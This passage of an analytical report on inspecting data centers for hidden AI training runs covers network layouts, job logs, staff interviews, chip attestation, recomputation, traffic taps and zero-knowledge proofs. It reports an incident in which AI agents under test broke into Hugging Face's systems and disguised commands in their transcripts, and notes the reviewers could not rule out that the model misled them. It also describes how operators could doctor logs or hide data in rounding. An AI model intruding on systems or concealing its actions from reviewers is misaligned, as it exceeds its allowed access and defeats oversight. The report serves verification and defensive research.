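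In the same 2025 experiments, training on four machines that pooled their results every 128 steps did slightly better than ordinary training. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that the compression method later used to train Covenant-72B caused almost no loss of quality in a 645-million-weight model.

None of these runs was close to the frontier. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. But the island layout could fail as a safeguard without supporting a frontier run. Suppose 20 islands at the reference site copied the Covenant method, with the same model and 20 minutes of computing between exchanges. Each exchange would take about five minutes over their 1-gigabit lines, so the islands would compute 79% of the time. In ninety days, they could perform about 6 × 10^24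 FLOP in total, six times the draft's ban threshold. With 100-megabit lines, they could still perform more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would need more than 300 islands, far more than the evidence covers. Douillard and colleagues found that a small model's quality fell slightly when they trained it on 16 groups instead of 8. The island layout is therefore good evidence against a run that large, but weak evidence against one a few times the lowest proposed limit.

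### Lines to other sites

Some companies already train ordinary models across several sites, using connections with much higher bandwidth. *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, says that OpenAI confirmed doing so for GPT-4.5, and quotes a description of a network between Microsoft's Azure regions that carries up to 400 terabits per second. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* says companies use several sites because one building often can't get enough power, cooling or space. Google, for instance, intends to treat a whole campus as a single system.

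Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* finds it technically feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel that far in glass, a small fraction of a one-second training step. Congestion and the cost of the network are larger obstacles than distance.

Inspectors at the reference site should therefore trace every fiber that leaves the building and check the speed of the equipment attached to it. Under the earlier assumptions, serving text from all 100,000 accelerators takes about 35 gigabits per second, so several terabits per second of external capacity would be more than a text service needs. Images, video and backups would also use bandwidth, so inspectors should give the operator a chance to explain the extra capacity.

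Inspectors could conclude much less from a modest external line. If the bandwidth in Google's simulation grows in proportion to the model's size, eight sites training a 100-billion-weight model with five-second steps would need only about 3.4 gigabits per second each, which could fit within the ordinary variation of the reference site's customer traffic. Google's system also keeps training when a whole group drops out and lets the group rejoin later, so an operator could disconnect the reference site when the notice arrived and let the run continue elsewhere.

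Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* argues that training over the internet is feasible at frontier scale, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. That limit offers little reassurance about a state with several large data centers, which already has the accelerators that volunteers would have to find.

### Why a fast network proves little

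If inspectors find the single-cluster layout instead, the site could run a frontier training job. But serving a large model to customers also takes fast links, because the model is spread over several chips. nacicankaya notes that the compute fabric carries both training and inference traffic. The inference traffic includes the stored results of processing a prompt, which one machine may pass to another that generates the answer.

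Running a text service is a more plausible reason for fast links among dozens or a few hundred accelerators than among 100,000. Inspectors could reasonably ask why the operator paid for about 3,100 more switches than the islands would need. A plausible innocent answer is that the operator didn't know what its customers would want, since a cloud company that rents the same machines for training one month and inference the next has to build for the more demanding job. Inspectors couldn't confirm this from the cables, but the operator's contracts and purchase orders might support it.

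### Switch settings and traffic counters

A switch's configuration also shows which ports are active and which machines may communicate. These settings can divide one physical cluster into many separate ones. Most switches also count the data that has passed through each port in each direction since the last reset.

These counts could help where the cabling is ambiguous. In an ordinary training run with a 100-billion-weight model and one step per second, each hall at the reference site would send the other halls at least 380 gigabytes per step, or about 3 exabytes (3 million terabytes) in ninety days. A hall's text traffic over the same period would be less than 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes). It would be hard to attribute a difference of more than a thousandfold to backups.

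For reinforcement learning, the difference is very small. If each hall received 200 gigabytes of new weights every ten minutes and passed them on internally, it would receive 2.6 petabytes in ninety days. Inspectors might mistake that for customer traffic or routine file copying.

In the island layout, counters are most useful on the external lines. An island serving text would move about 44 terabytes in ninety days, while one of the 20 islands in the Covenant-style run would move about 200. Inspectors would still have to identify the extra traffic, since a service that handles images could easily produce as much.

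An operator can reset a switch's counters in seconds, and restarting the switch usually resets them too. Inspectors can check how long each switch has been running. If all 3,900 restarted on the day of the notice, the operator would have to explain why, although a software update could be the reason. Readings taken an hour apart during the visit are harder to dispute, but they cover only that hour. With independent network taps, inspectors wouldn't have to rely on the operator's switches, but Baker and colleagues say suitable taps still need to be developed, and someone would have to install them in advance.

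### Rewiring before the visit

An operator can make a single cluster look like several separate ones within minutes by switching off ports in software. The cables would still be there, so inspectors should estimate what the site could do from the cables, and treat the configuration only as the operator's claim about current use. They can also have the operator switch the ports back on and run a speed test between halls the inspectors choose.

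Pulling the cables out takes longer. About 100,000 of them lead up from the first layer of switches at the reference site. If a technician needs one minute per cable, 50 technicians could unplug them all in about 33 hours. That is longer than the 24 hours' notice in the nuclear Additional Protocol, but well within the five days that a host can take under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Only 80 cables lead out of each hall, so the same team could separate the halls in about half an hour.

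Unplugging would leave more than 2,300 switches in the upper layers with nothing to connect. The operator could remove the switches too, but would then need somewhere to store them and up to 400,000 optical modules. Inspectors might notice empty cable trays and racks, or find purchase orders for equipment that is no longer in the building. If the operator had unplugged only the 1,600 cables between halls, inspectors would have far less to notice, since a port emptied the day before looks the same as one that was never used.

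## Reading job logs, stored files and staff accounts

Inspectors can learn little from chips and cables about how a data center was used in past months, so they need the operator's records and its employees' memories. Engineers can't keep a large cluster running without recording what it does, so a ninety-day training run would normally leave entries in all of the following places.

| Record | What it contains | What a ninety-day run would add |
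|---|---|---|
| Scheduler accounts | User, number of chips, start and end of each job | One huge job, or a chain of large ones |
| Chip telemetry | Power, temperature, memory use, errors | Thousands of chips busy and idle at the same moments |
| Server-management logs | Restarts, hardware faults, updates | Faults followed by a restart of many servers at once |
| Storage metadata | Name, size, owner and date of each file | Very large files of equal size at regular intervals |
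| Checkpoints | Weights and the training software's bookkeeping | The model itself and the number of steps completed |
| Experiment dashboards | Charts of prediction error and speed | A curve that falls for weeks |
| Failure tickets | Fault, machine, repair | Urgent repairs at all hours |
| Access badges and bills | Who came in, what the operator paid for | Night visits by technicians, replacement parts |

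The scheduler is the program that assigns chips to jobs. If its logs are genuine, inspectors can calculate fairly well how much computing a job could have done. At the reference site, a job on 90,000 accelerators for 32 days would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But the logs don't reliably show what a job was for, because users name their own jobs and a service for customers could occupy the same chips for just as long. To learn the job's purpose, inspectors need the code, the dashboards or the checkpoints, which the operator would most want to shield as trade secrets.

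Some of the most detailed data may be gone by the time inspectors arrive. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta tool that collects tracing data from every GPU in a job every 5 to 20 seconds to find the machine that is slowing down the others. The servers keep this data in memory only temporarily. It takes up less than a megabyte per GPU, or under 100 gigabytes at the reference site, so inspectors could copy it quickly, but it would cover only the recent past.

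Repair records can reveal details of the model as well as the fault. Meta's engineers once traced a calculation error to 32 neighboring weights in a model with 2 trillion weights. An inspector who read a ticket about that repair would learn the model's size without opening a checkpoint.

### What long runs have left on record

Engineers have published failure records for several real runs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites the oldest of Meta's figures here, which are for its OPT-175B model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers Meta's largest Llama 3 model, and Salpekar and colleagues cover a later job about twice that size. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives figures for a ByteDance run, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a much smaller cluster.

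| Run | Accelerators | Period | Interruptions | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 2 weeks | More than 40 | – |
| Llama 3 405B | Up to 16,384 | 54 days | 466 | Under 10% |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | About 10 weeks | 678 | 3 to 5% |
| ByteDance job | 9,600 | 3 months | – | 3% |
| Smaller cluster | 504 | 55 days | 17 | – |

The ten-week figure for the later Meta job is calculated from its 678 interruptions and its rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, assuming eight GPUs per server. Of the 466 interruptions to Llama 3, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Hardware caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions.

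At the later job's rate, a run on all 12,500 servers at the reference site would stop about 29 times a day. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, or 80 a day, and *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. Over ninety days, the operator would have records of roughly 2,600 to 7,200 interruptions.

Inspectors can't reliably estimate the size of a run from its number of failures, because failure rates vary too much between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs. That is about five times the failure rate per GPU in the 504-GPU cluster.

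The way a training run restarts after a failure is more distinctive. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reconstructs training runs from logs that list when each attempt started and ended, and at which training step. If a job fails at step 12,300 and its last checkpoint dates from step 12,000, the next job starts at 12,000 and repeats 300 steps. A long run therefore looks like a chain of jobs, each starting slightly before the step where the previous one stopped. An inference service has no training-step count, and when one of its servers fails, the others keep running.

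A training run can appear in the scheduler's accounts as a series of separate jobs with gaps between them, so inspectors who searched only for a single ninety-day job could miss it. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training in which the team had to submit a new job by hand after every error. Once other users had access to the cluster, each new job also had to wait until enough machines were free. An operator could disguise the series by giving each job a different user and name, but the step numbers in the training logs would still continue from one job to the next.

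Newer training software makes the chain of jobs harder to find. A job that holds spare GPUs can replace a failed one without returning its machines to the scheduler, which may then list only one job. Meta's latest method restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the fault. When Salpekar and colleagues restarted the whole run after each failure on about 98,000 GPUs, recovery took up to 10 of every 18 minutes, which left 44% of the time for training. Restarting only the affected group raises that share to 80%. Site-wide power use would no longer collapse at every failure, but the logs should still show groups of thousands of GPUs leaving the same job and rejoining it.

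Engineers also interrupt training themselves. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) counts 9,582 manual restarts in three months, mostly because engineers wanted to change the code or test new settings. These restarts are useful to inspectors because an engineer who changes a run usually writes down why. The paper also counts 38,236 failures with a clear error message and 5,948 without one over the same period. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* attributes those two failure figures to the 9,600-GPU job, but ByteDance's counts cover every language-model training job on its platform.

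Most of these records come from pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate attempts would keep much the same logs as machines running a model for customers, so inspectors would have to check how often the machines loaded new weights and where the weights came from.

### Testing records that the operator controls

The operator can edit nearly everything in the first table, so inspectors would have to compare the records with one another. Suppose a GPU's memory fails at 3:12 a.m. during a large job. The scheduler records that the job stopped, and the server's system log records a numbered error code from the GPU's driver. *From Detection to Recovery* describes engineers who detected failures mainly from such log entries. A technician opens a ticket and scans a badge to enter. Some days later, the manufacturer receives the broken part.

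To remove that event, someone would have to change four records inside the building and one outside it. Memory faults of this kind caused 155 of the 678 interruptions in the later Meta job, so a ninety-day run at the reference site could have hundreds of them. As with the racks, inspectors could check a random sample of 59 events from one log against the others, and would very likely find a forgery if at least 5% of that log's events were inconsistent with the other records.

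Small irregularities in the logs are also hard to fake. Llama 3 trained 1 to 2% faster or slower depending on the time of day. Meta attributes this to midday heat, which affected how fast the chips ran, in a passage of its report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Inspectors could compare logged speeds with weather records, although the effect may be weaker in a liquid-cooled hall. If a site claims to serve customers, the customers' own invoices and usage records are a better test, unless the state also controls the customers.

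Inspectors can check the totals against the energy meter. Suppose the scheduler's records at the reference site show 120 million accelerator-hours spent serving customers over ninety days and the other 96 million idle. A busy accelerator draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the building's load. Assume an idle one still draws 0.7 kilowatts, because its server, network and cooling stay on.

expected energy = busy hours × 1.4 kilowatts + idle hours × 0.7 kilowatts

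The log then accounts for 235 gigawatt-hours, but the utility's meter recorded 280. Each accelerator-hour that the operator wrongly listed as idle adds 0.7 kilowatt-hours to the gap, so the missing 45 gigawatt-hours would correspond to 64 million of these hours. For the error margin, we assume that the meter could be off by 1% and each of the two power figures by 0.07 kilowatts.

| | Lowest estimate | Central estimate | Highest estimate |
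|---|---|---|---|
| Energy the log explains, in gigawatt-hours | 250 | 235 | 220 |
| Metered energy | 277 | 280 | 283 |
| Unexplained energy | 27 | 45 | 63 |
| Unlogged accelerator-hours | 38 million | 64 million | 90 million |
| FLOP at 40% utilization | 5.5 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

Inspectors could say with some confidence that the log is incomplete, but not whether the missing work exceeded 10^26 FLOP or was training. A gap under 18 gigawatt-hours would have been within the margin of error, so an operator could hide about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP without detection. The comparison would also miss a training run if the operator logged all of its hours but labeled it as a customer service.

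Wasil and colleagues doubt that records like these would be enough, and think inspectors would probably need activity logs from the chips themselves. Inspectors would use those logs to check that each chip had stayed within its declared purpose and agreed limits and had run only licensed code. Wasil and colleagues list "doctoring logs" as one way to defeat a data-center inspection. They also warn that advanced chips without such logging features are already in circulation, so states would have to retrofit them or phase them out.

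The paper states this requirement in a note to a diagram and doesn't work out how much an inspector could learn from ordinary records. The energy example suggests that such records could expose a very large run that someone had hidden carelessly. Wasil and colleagues are probably right about the requirement for a smaller run, or for one under a false label with consistent paperwork, at least if the host state helps forge the records.

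### An outside review of OpenAI's logs

This kind of reconstruction can be slow even when the operator cooperates. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19. Although OpenAI had unrestricted access to its own systems and knew how they worked, it didn't publish its reconstruction until August 26, more than five weeks later, after hiring the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate the main findings.

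Three outside reviewers published their own account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two were from the AI evaluation group METR and one was from the safety organization Redwood Research. OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done. The reviewers could ask for more data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They also questioned nine researchers in some depth.

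OpenAI had planned for the reviewers to spend two days on its premises, but they spent six, over three visits, because the earlier data had gaps. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, the company ran a broader search and supplied 1,196. Each return visit led them to expand and revise their report substantially. Inspectors at a data center should therefore write the searches themselves, or at least see how the operator chose its files.

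To test whether the transcripts were complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small parts. None gave the time of each action, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times with the staff time and computing power available, so the reviewers estimated them.

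The reviewers could not determine whether all the records were genuine. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had disguised as something else. The examples the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board in any important way, but could not rule that out either. The software under investigation made these forgeries, while OpenAI was trying to help. A hostile operator would have engineers, more time and a clearer idea of what the inspectors would look for.

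The review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI set the period it covered, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The resulting report, which is 91 pages long according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), covers how the agents behaved but not how their training had produced that behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has acknowledged a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published text. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted reviewers to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

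### How much a team could read in three days

Eight inspectors working ten hours a day for three days would have 240 hours to examine the records. They wouldn't need AI for the scheduler accounts or the meter readings. Ordinary database software can sort every job by accelerator-hours in minutes, and an experienced engineer could pick out the largest ones on the first morning. Getting the data into a usable format would probably take longer than analyzing it.

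Text takes much longer to review. At two minutes each, 7,200 failure tickets would take all of the team's 240 hours. Staff messages would take even longer. If 500 employees each write 40 messages a day, at 50 words per message, they produce 90 million words in ninety days. At 250 words a minute, the team could read 3.6 million words in 240 hours, or 4% of the total, if it did nothing else.

The team could cover all of it with AI tools. Wijk and colleagues used agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze their material, which included many transcripts of several million tokens each. They estimate that the agents used about $400,000 worth of computing over the six days, and say a similar investigation would have been infeasible in that time without them.

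But the agents made errors that the reviewers missed for some time, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The reviewers had to rely on summaries that they couldn't fully check. Reading a thousand pages at 500 words a page takes one person about 33 hours, more than an inspector would have. Relying on summaries is tolerable if inspectors use AI to find a suspicious job or message and then read the original themselves. Clearing a site because an AI model had read everything and found nothing would be much riskier.

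Inspectors would also have to agree with the host on which model to use. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the break-in, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. A host state would be unlikely to let inspectors send its engineers' messages to a model in the accusing country, and inspectors would have reason to distrust a model the host supplied. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in being able to wipe an AI auditor's memory of confidential information afterwards, but they think it is unclear when AI auditors will be reliable enough.

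### Asking the people who work there

Staff remember things that nobody wrote down, and a large project involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies listed for well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others who might know something, such as data center maintenance staff.

Inspectors would do best to ask about ordinary work, such as what the longest outage of the past ninety days was and what it stopped, or which project needed the most storage. A technician may not know what the chips were computing but will remember how urgent the repairs were. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-weight model on 480 GPUs. The whole job had to restart whenever one GPU failed, so the team kept four spare servers ready and swapped them in at once. In a service for customers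 that has spare capacity, a broken server can often wait until morning.

The inspectors would interview people separately, then compare their answers with one another and with the tickets and badge records. Twenty one-hour interviews with two inspectors each would take 40 of the team's 240 hours. Baker and colleagues think that employees could agree to lie but might struggle to do it convincingly. They also suggest limiting questions to an agreed scope, so the host has less reason to fear for its secrets.

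Weapons inspectors have used interviews for decades, with mixed results. The IAEA can interview declared nuclear personnel during its inspections, as Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance*. But Baker and colleagues observe that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services instead of finding them itself. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his security apparatus worked. Hans Blix, who led a later UN team there, told the Security Council in March 2003 that his inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so refusing a private interview was poor evidence of guilt.

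A state hiding a training run can put the people who know about it on leave or staff the project only with people it trusts. Harack and colleagues therefore consider interviews useful when the stakes are low but severely limited when the stakes are high. Baker and colleagues add that fewer people could know about a run as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

Rewards might persuade some employees to come forward. Wasil and colleagues point to the US program for reporting securities violations, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. American law protected them, but an engineer at the reference site would still live in the host state after the inspectors left, and the security services would know who had spent an hour alone with the inspectors. Baker and colleagues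 suggest giving all staff regular private meetings with inspectors, so that attending one doesn't make anyone stand out. Under an agreement, those meetings would have to start long before anyone suspected the site.

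## Checking workloads by hardware signatures and by running them again

An operator can edit its logs and pressure its staff, so researchers have looked for evidence of computing work that is harder to fake. One approach relies on secret keys inside the chips. Another is recomputation, in which inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Nearly all of these methods work much better if they are in place before a training run begins.

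### Signed answers from a chip

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which device it is and what software it has loaded. It works like this:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, a small built-in program calculates a fingerprint of the firmware before running it. The firmware then does the same for the next layer of software. Such a fingerprint, called a hash, is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the original.
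3. Inspectors send the chip a random number that nobody has used before, so the operator can't replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprints with its secret key.
5. Inspectors check the signature against the maker's certificate and compare the fingerprints with those of software they have approved.

If everything matches, a device with that key had loaded that software when it answered. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that some AI accelerators already support this as part of confidential computing, a set of security features meant to protect data while a chip processes it.

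The answer covers one chip at one time, so it doesn't show what the other 99,999 accelerators at the reference site were doing, or what the same chip did last month. Even for that chip, knowing the software may not show whether it was training a model, because common AI software can both train models and run them. To exclude training, inspectors would need to approve software that can only serve a fixed model. They would also need to make sure the answer came from the chip in front of them, since a server could forward the question to a genuine chip in another building.

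Attackers with physical access have bypassed such protections before, and an operator hiding a run could practice on its own chips. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Nvidia does not claim that the H100 resists sophisticated physical attacks.

Rival states have a more basic reason for distrust, because anyone who controls the factory keys could certify a fake device. China would have to trust Nvidia, and the United States a Chinese chipmaker. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advises states to give up on building complex chips that both sides trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control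 researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that special verification chips would take six to ten years to design, make, certify and install.

### Repeating part of a training run

Recomputation lets inspectors check a workload without relying on the chip that did the original work. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to apply recomputation to training. The trainer saves checkpoints and records which data it used at each step. A verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next few steps with the same data, and checks whether the result matches the following checkpoint. The verifier does this only for a random selection of steps, because repeating the whole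 run would take as much computation as the original.

The method was meant to settle who had trained a stolen model and to check work done on other people's computers. Its security depends on training being hard to run backwards. A thief who has only the finished weights would have to invent a believable series of checkpoints leading to them. Jia and colleagues calculated that reversing the training steps takes at least as much work as training does.

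*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) disputes that the method is secure. A re-run rarely gives exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to accept any result within some distance of the recorded checkpoint. A forger may be able to exploit that tolerance by declaring a tiny step size and supplying checkpoints that are almost identical to one another. The verifier's re-run then barely moves the weights, so it can end close enough to the next forged checkpoint to pass, even though no training produced that checkpoint.

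*SciCheck* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing the error with how far the weights moved during the segment. It also requires the trainer to publish a combined fingerprint of the checkpoints after each pass through the training data, before anyone knows which segments the verifier will choose. The trainer then keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest to save storage. This is practical for a scientist who cooperates throughout, but inspectors who arrived months later could check only the segments that had been kept.

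A related method, proof-of-training-data, relies on a model's tendency to predict text unusually well for a short time after training on it. The verifier tests each checkpoint on the data that the trainer says it used just before saving that checkpoint, so there is much less to recompute. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that a good match doesn't rule out additional, undeclared data, which such tests often miss. *OVIG* (2026) raises a similar concern about tests based only on traces of the data or on the finished model's behavior. An operator that wanted to exceed a compute limit could therefore declare part of a run honestly and hide the rest.

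Repeating a few steps of a very large run is feasible. At 40% utilization, a one-second training step on all 100,000 accelerators at the reference site takes 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Ten trusted servers with eight accelerators each could repeat it in about 21 minutes, provided the model fits in their memory. They could repeat 59 steps, the same sample size as for the racks, in about 20 hours.

Liu and Sharma tested a newer system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The system records a compressed fingerprint of the weights at every update and adds it to a signed chain in which each entry depends on the one before. It also repeats a random selection of updates. For the largest model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

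That model had only about one two-hundredth as many weights as Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The practical version of the system also relies on a deliberately obscured signing program and assumes that the trainer cannot copy or imitate it. This may be good enough for Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard of research models, but a state could put far more effort into breaking it.

These methods can only confirm training that the operator has declared. If the operator of the reference site says it only serves customers, it won't hand over any training checkpoints. Inspectors could rerun a sample of customer requests instead, but the operator would need to hand over fingerprints of all its stored answers before the sample is drawn, so that it couldn't invent old answers after learning which ones were chosen. Even that wouldn't reveal a training run on machines for which the operator listed no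 requests.

### Why a re-run may not match

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. An accelerator does huge numbers of additions in parallel, and their order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests it handles together.

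These differences are usually harmless, but an operator could use them to hide information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even if a verifier regenerates the answers with the same random choices, about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token can go undetected. If each accelerator at the reference site generated 1,000 tokens a second, the operator could smuggle out 10 megabits per second inside ordinary-looking answers. At that rate, sending a two-terabyte file of model weights would take about 18 days.

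Better record-keeping could close most of this gap. According to Cankaya, an exact re-run requires the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes while a service is running. With these details, a program can reproduce the original rounding on different hardware, as Cankaya has demonstrated on Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights.

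Training is harder to reproduce because many more chips have to combine their results in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing identical results slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. When several chips share the work of a single layer, current ways of fixing the order can reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64 to 89%.

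Reinforcement learning is also hard to detect by rerunning workloads, because its practice attempts are real inference and would all match if inspectors repeated them with the right weights. Inspectors would do better to check whether the weights change. On a first visit, they could choose some servers and give each the same questions twice, an hour apart, with random sampling turned off and the batch size fixed. A model serving customers would normally give identical answers both times, while a model in training would probably start to give different ones. However, an operator who expected the test could stop updating the weights for the hour.

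### Recording traffic for later audits

A network tap could give inspectors a record that the operator can't rewrite. Harack and colleagues proposed a "digital perimeter" that records fingerprints of a cluster's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues later designed a device for the network lines that connect a data center to the outside world.

The device would handle data in this order:

- It overwrites parts of each data packet's header that the operator could use to hide messages. The new values come from random numbers that both sides help generate, so neither can choose them.
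- It sends packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could also carry a message.
- It calculates fingerprints of the packets' contents and sends only those to the inspecting side.
- A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspecting side receives, so the operator can confirm that no secrets leave with the fingerprints.

Months later, inspectors could pick a fingerprint at random, and the operator would have to supply the original data. A guarded group of computers would check that the data match the fingerprint and then repeat the computation. The operator would fail the check if the data were missing or didn't match. If the computers couldn't reproduce the result, there would be an investigation, since a technical fault could also be the cause.

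Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would generate 1,260 petabytes of outgoing text a year for the operator to store, plus 200 petabytes of fingerprints for the verifier. Hard drives for the text would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting.

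The same researcher, writing on Substack as nacicankaya, estimates that taps on the outside lines would initially cost less than 0.01% of the data center's cost. Taps on the much faster internal network would cost about 0.2 to 1.5% and would probably record only random samples. If the reference site cost $5 billion, the outside taps would cost less than $500,000 and the internal taps about $10 million to $75 million.

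Similar equipment already monitors traffic at stock exchanges, but nobody has built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues have a Python simulation that handles about 39 megabits per second, but they expect a site of this size to send about 320,000. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Taps on the outside lines are meant to stop the operator from getting the results of hidden training out of the building, but they wouldn't prevent the training itself. An employee could still leave with the results on a hard drive unless guards controlled the doors. The fingerprints can help reveal hidden work indirectly, because they give inspectors a reliable record of customer traffic to subtract from what the accelerators could have done.

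Cankaya has since proposed a larger system that would put taps around smaller groups of machines. For serving customers, a group could be a few hundred accelerators. For training, it might have to include the whole cluster, because the chips exchange so much data. Three separate sets of computers inside the data center would carry out the audits, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. They would release a result only if all three agreed.

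The audits could be small. By Cankaya's calculation, which works like the earlier one for racks, inspectors who find no false records in about 300 checks can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the records are false. At the reference site, they would need about 930 such checks to rule out 10^24 FLOP of hidden work over ninety days. Both numbers depend on the assumptions that every stretch of accelerator time is equally likely to be selected and that a check always detects a false record.

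Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks experts to find its flaws. The draft does not settle how to install the taps securely, how to power them, or what should happen when a fault looks like cheating. The design also needs guards or cameras to make sure that no cable bypasses a tap. It would not help at a site that inspectors were entering for the first time.

### Filling a machine's memory

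Inspectors could also try to prove that a machine has no room left for a hidden model. They would fill its memory with random data that can't be compressed, then request randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns every piece correctly and fast enough, it must have kept the random data and overwritten whatever was there before.

The speed of the answers matters because a machine could secretly store the random data elsewhere. Cankaya gives typical read times of 70 to 200 nanoseconds for a server's own memory and 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds for another server's memory. Filling a group of machines' working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling their built-in drives would take hours.

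Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun experiments with memory wiping, which Cankaya describes as early-stage. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a device on the network can reliably distinguish one server's memory from another's by the delay. Flash drives also have some spare capacity that a user can't easily overwrite.

For a short-notice inspection, the bigger drawback of memory wiping is that it destroys evidence. If a checkpoint were still in memory or on a drive, inspectors would want to find it before wiping anything. Wiping would be more useful after inspectors had found a violation, to make sure a prohibited model was gone from a machine, though it wouldn't show whether a copy existed elsewhere.

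### Mathematical proofs that keep secrets

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The operator would first publish a fingerprint of the model's weights. It could then prove that those weights had produced a particular answer, and inspectors could check the proof without seeing the weights or having to trust the operator's chips.

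The difficulty has been the computing time needed to produce a proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a system called ZKML that took about an hour to prove that an answer came from a model with 81 million weights. A later system, zkLLM, handled a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

In November 2026, Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, researchers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The figures below are for a single H100.

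| FlashProve test | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model | About 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Speed of making proofs | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads |
| GPU cost compared with ordinary software | About 72 times overall, 94 times at the heaviest load |

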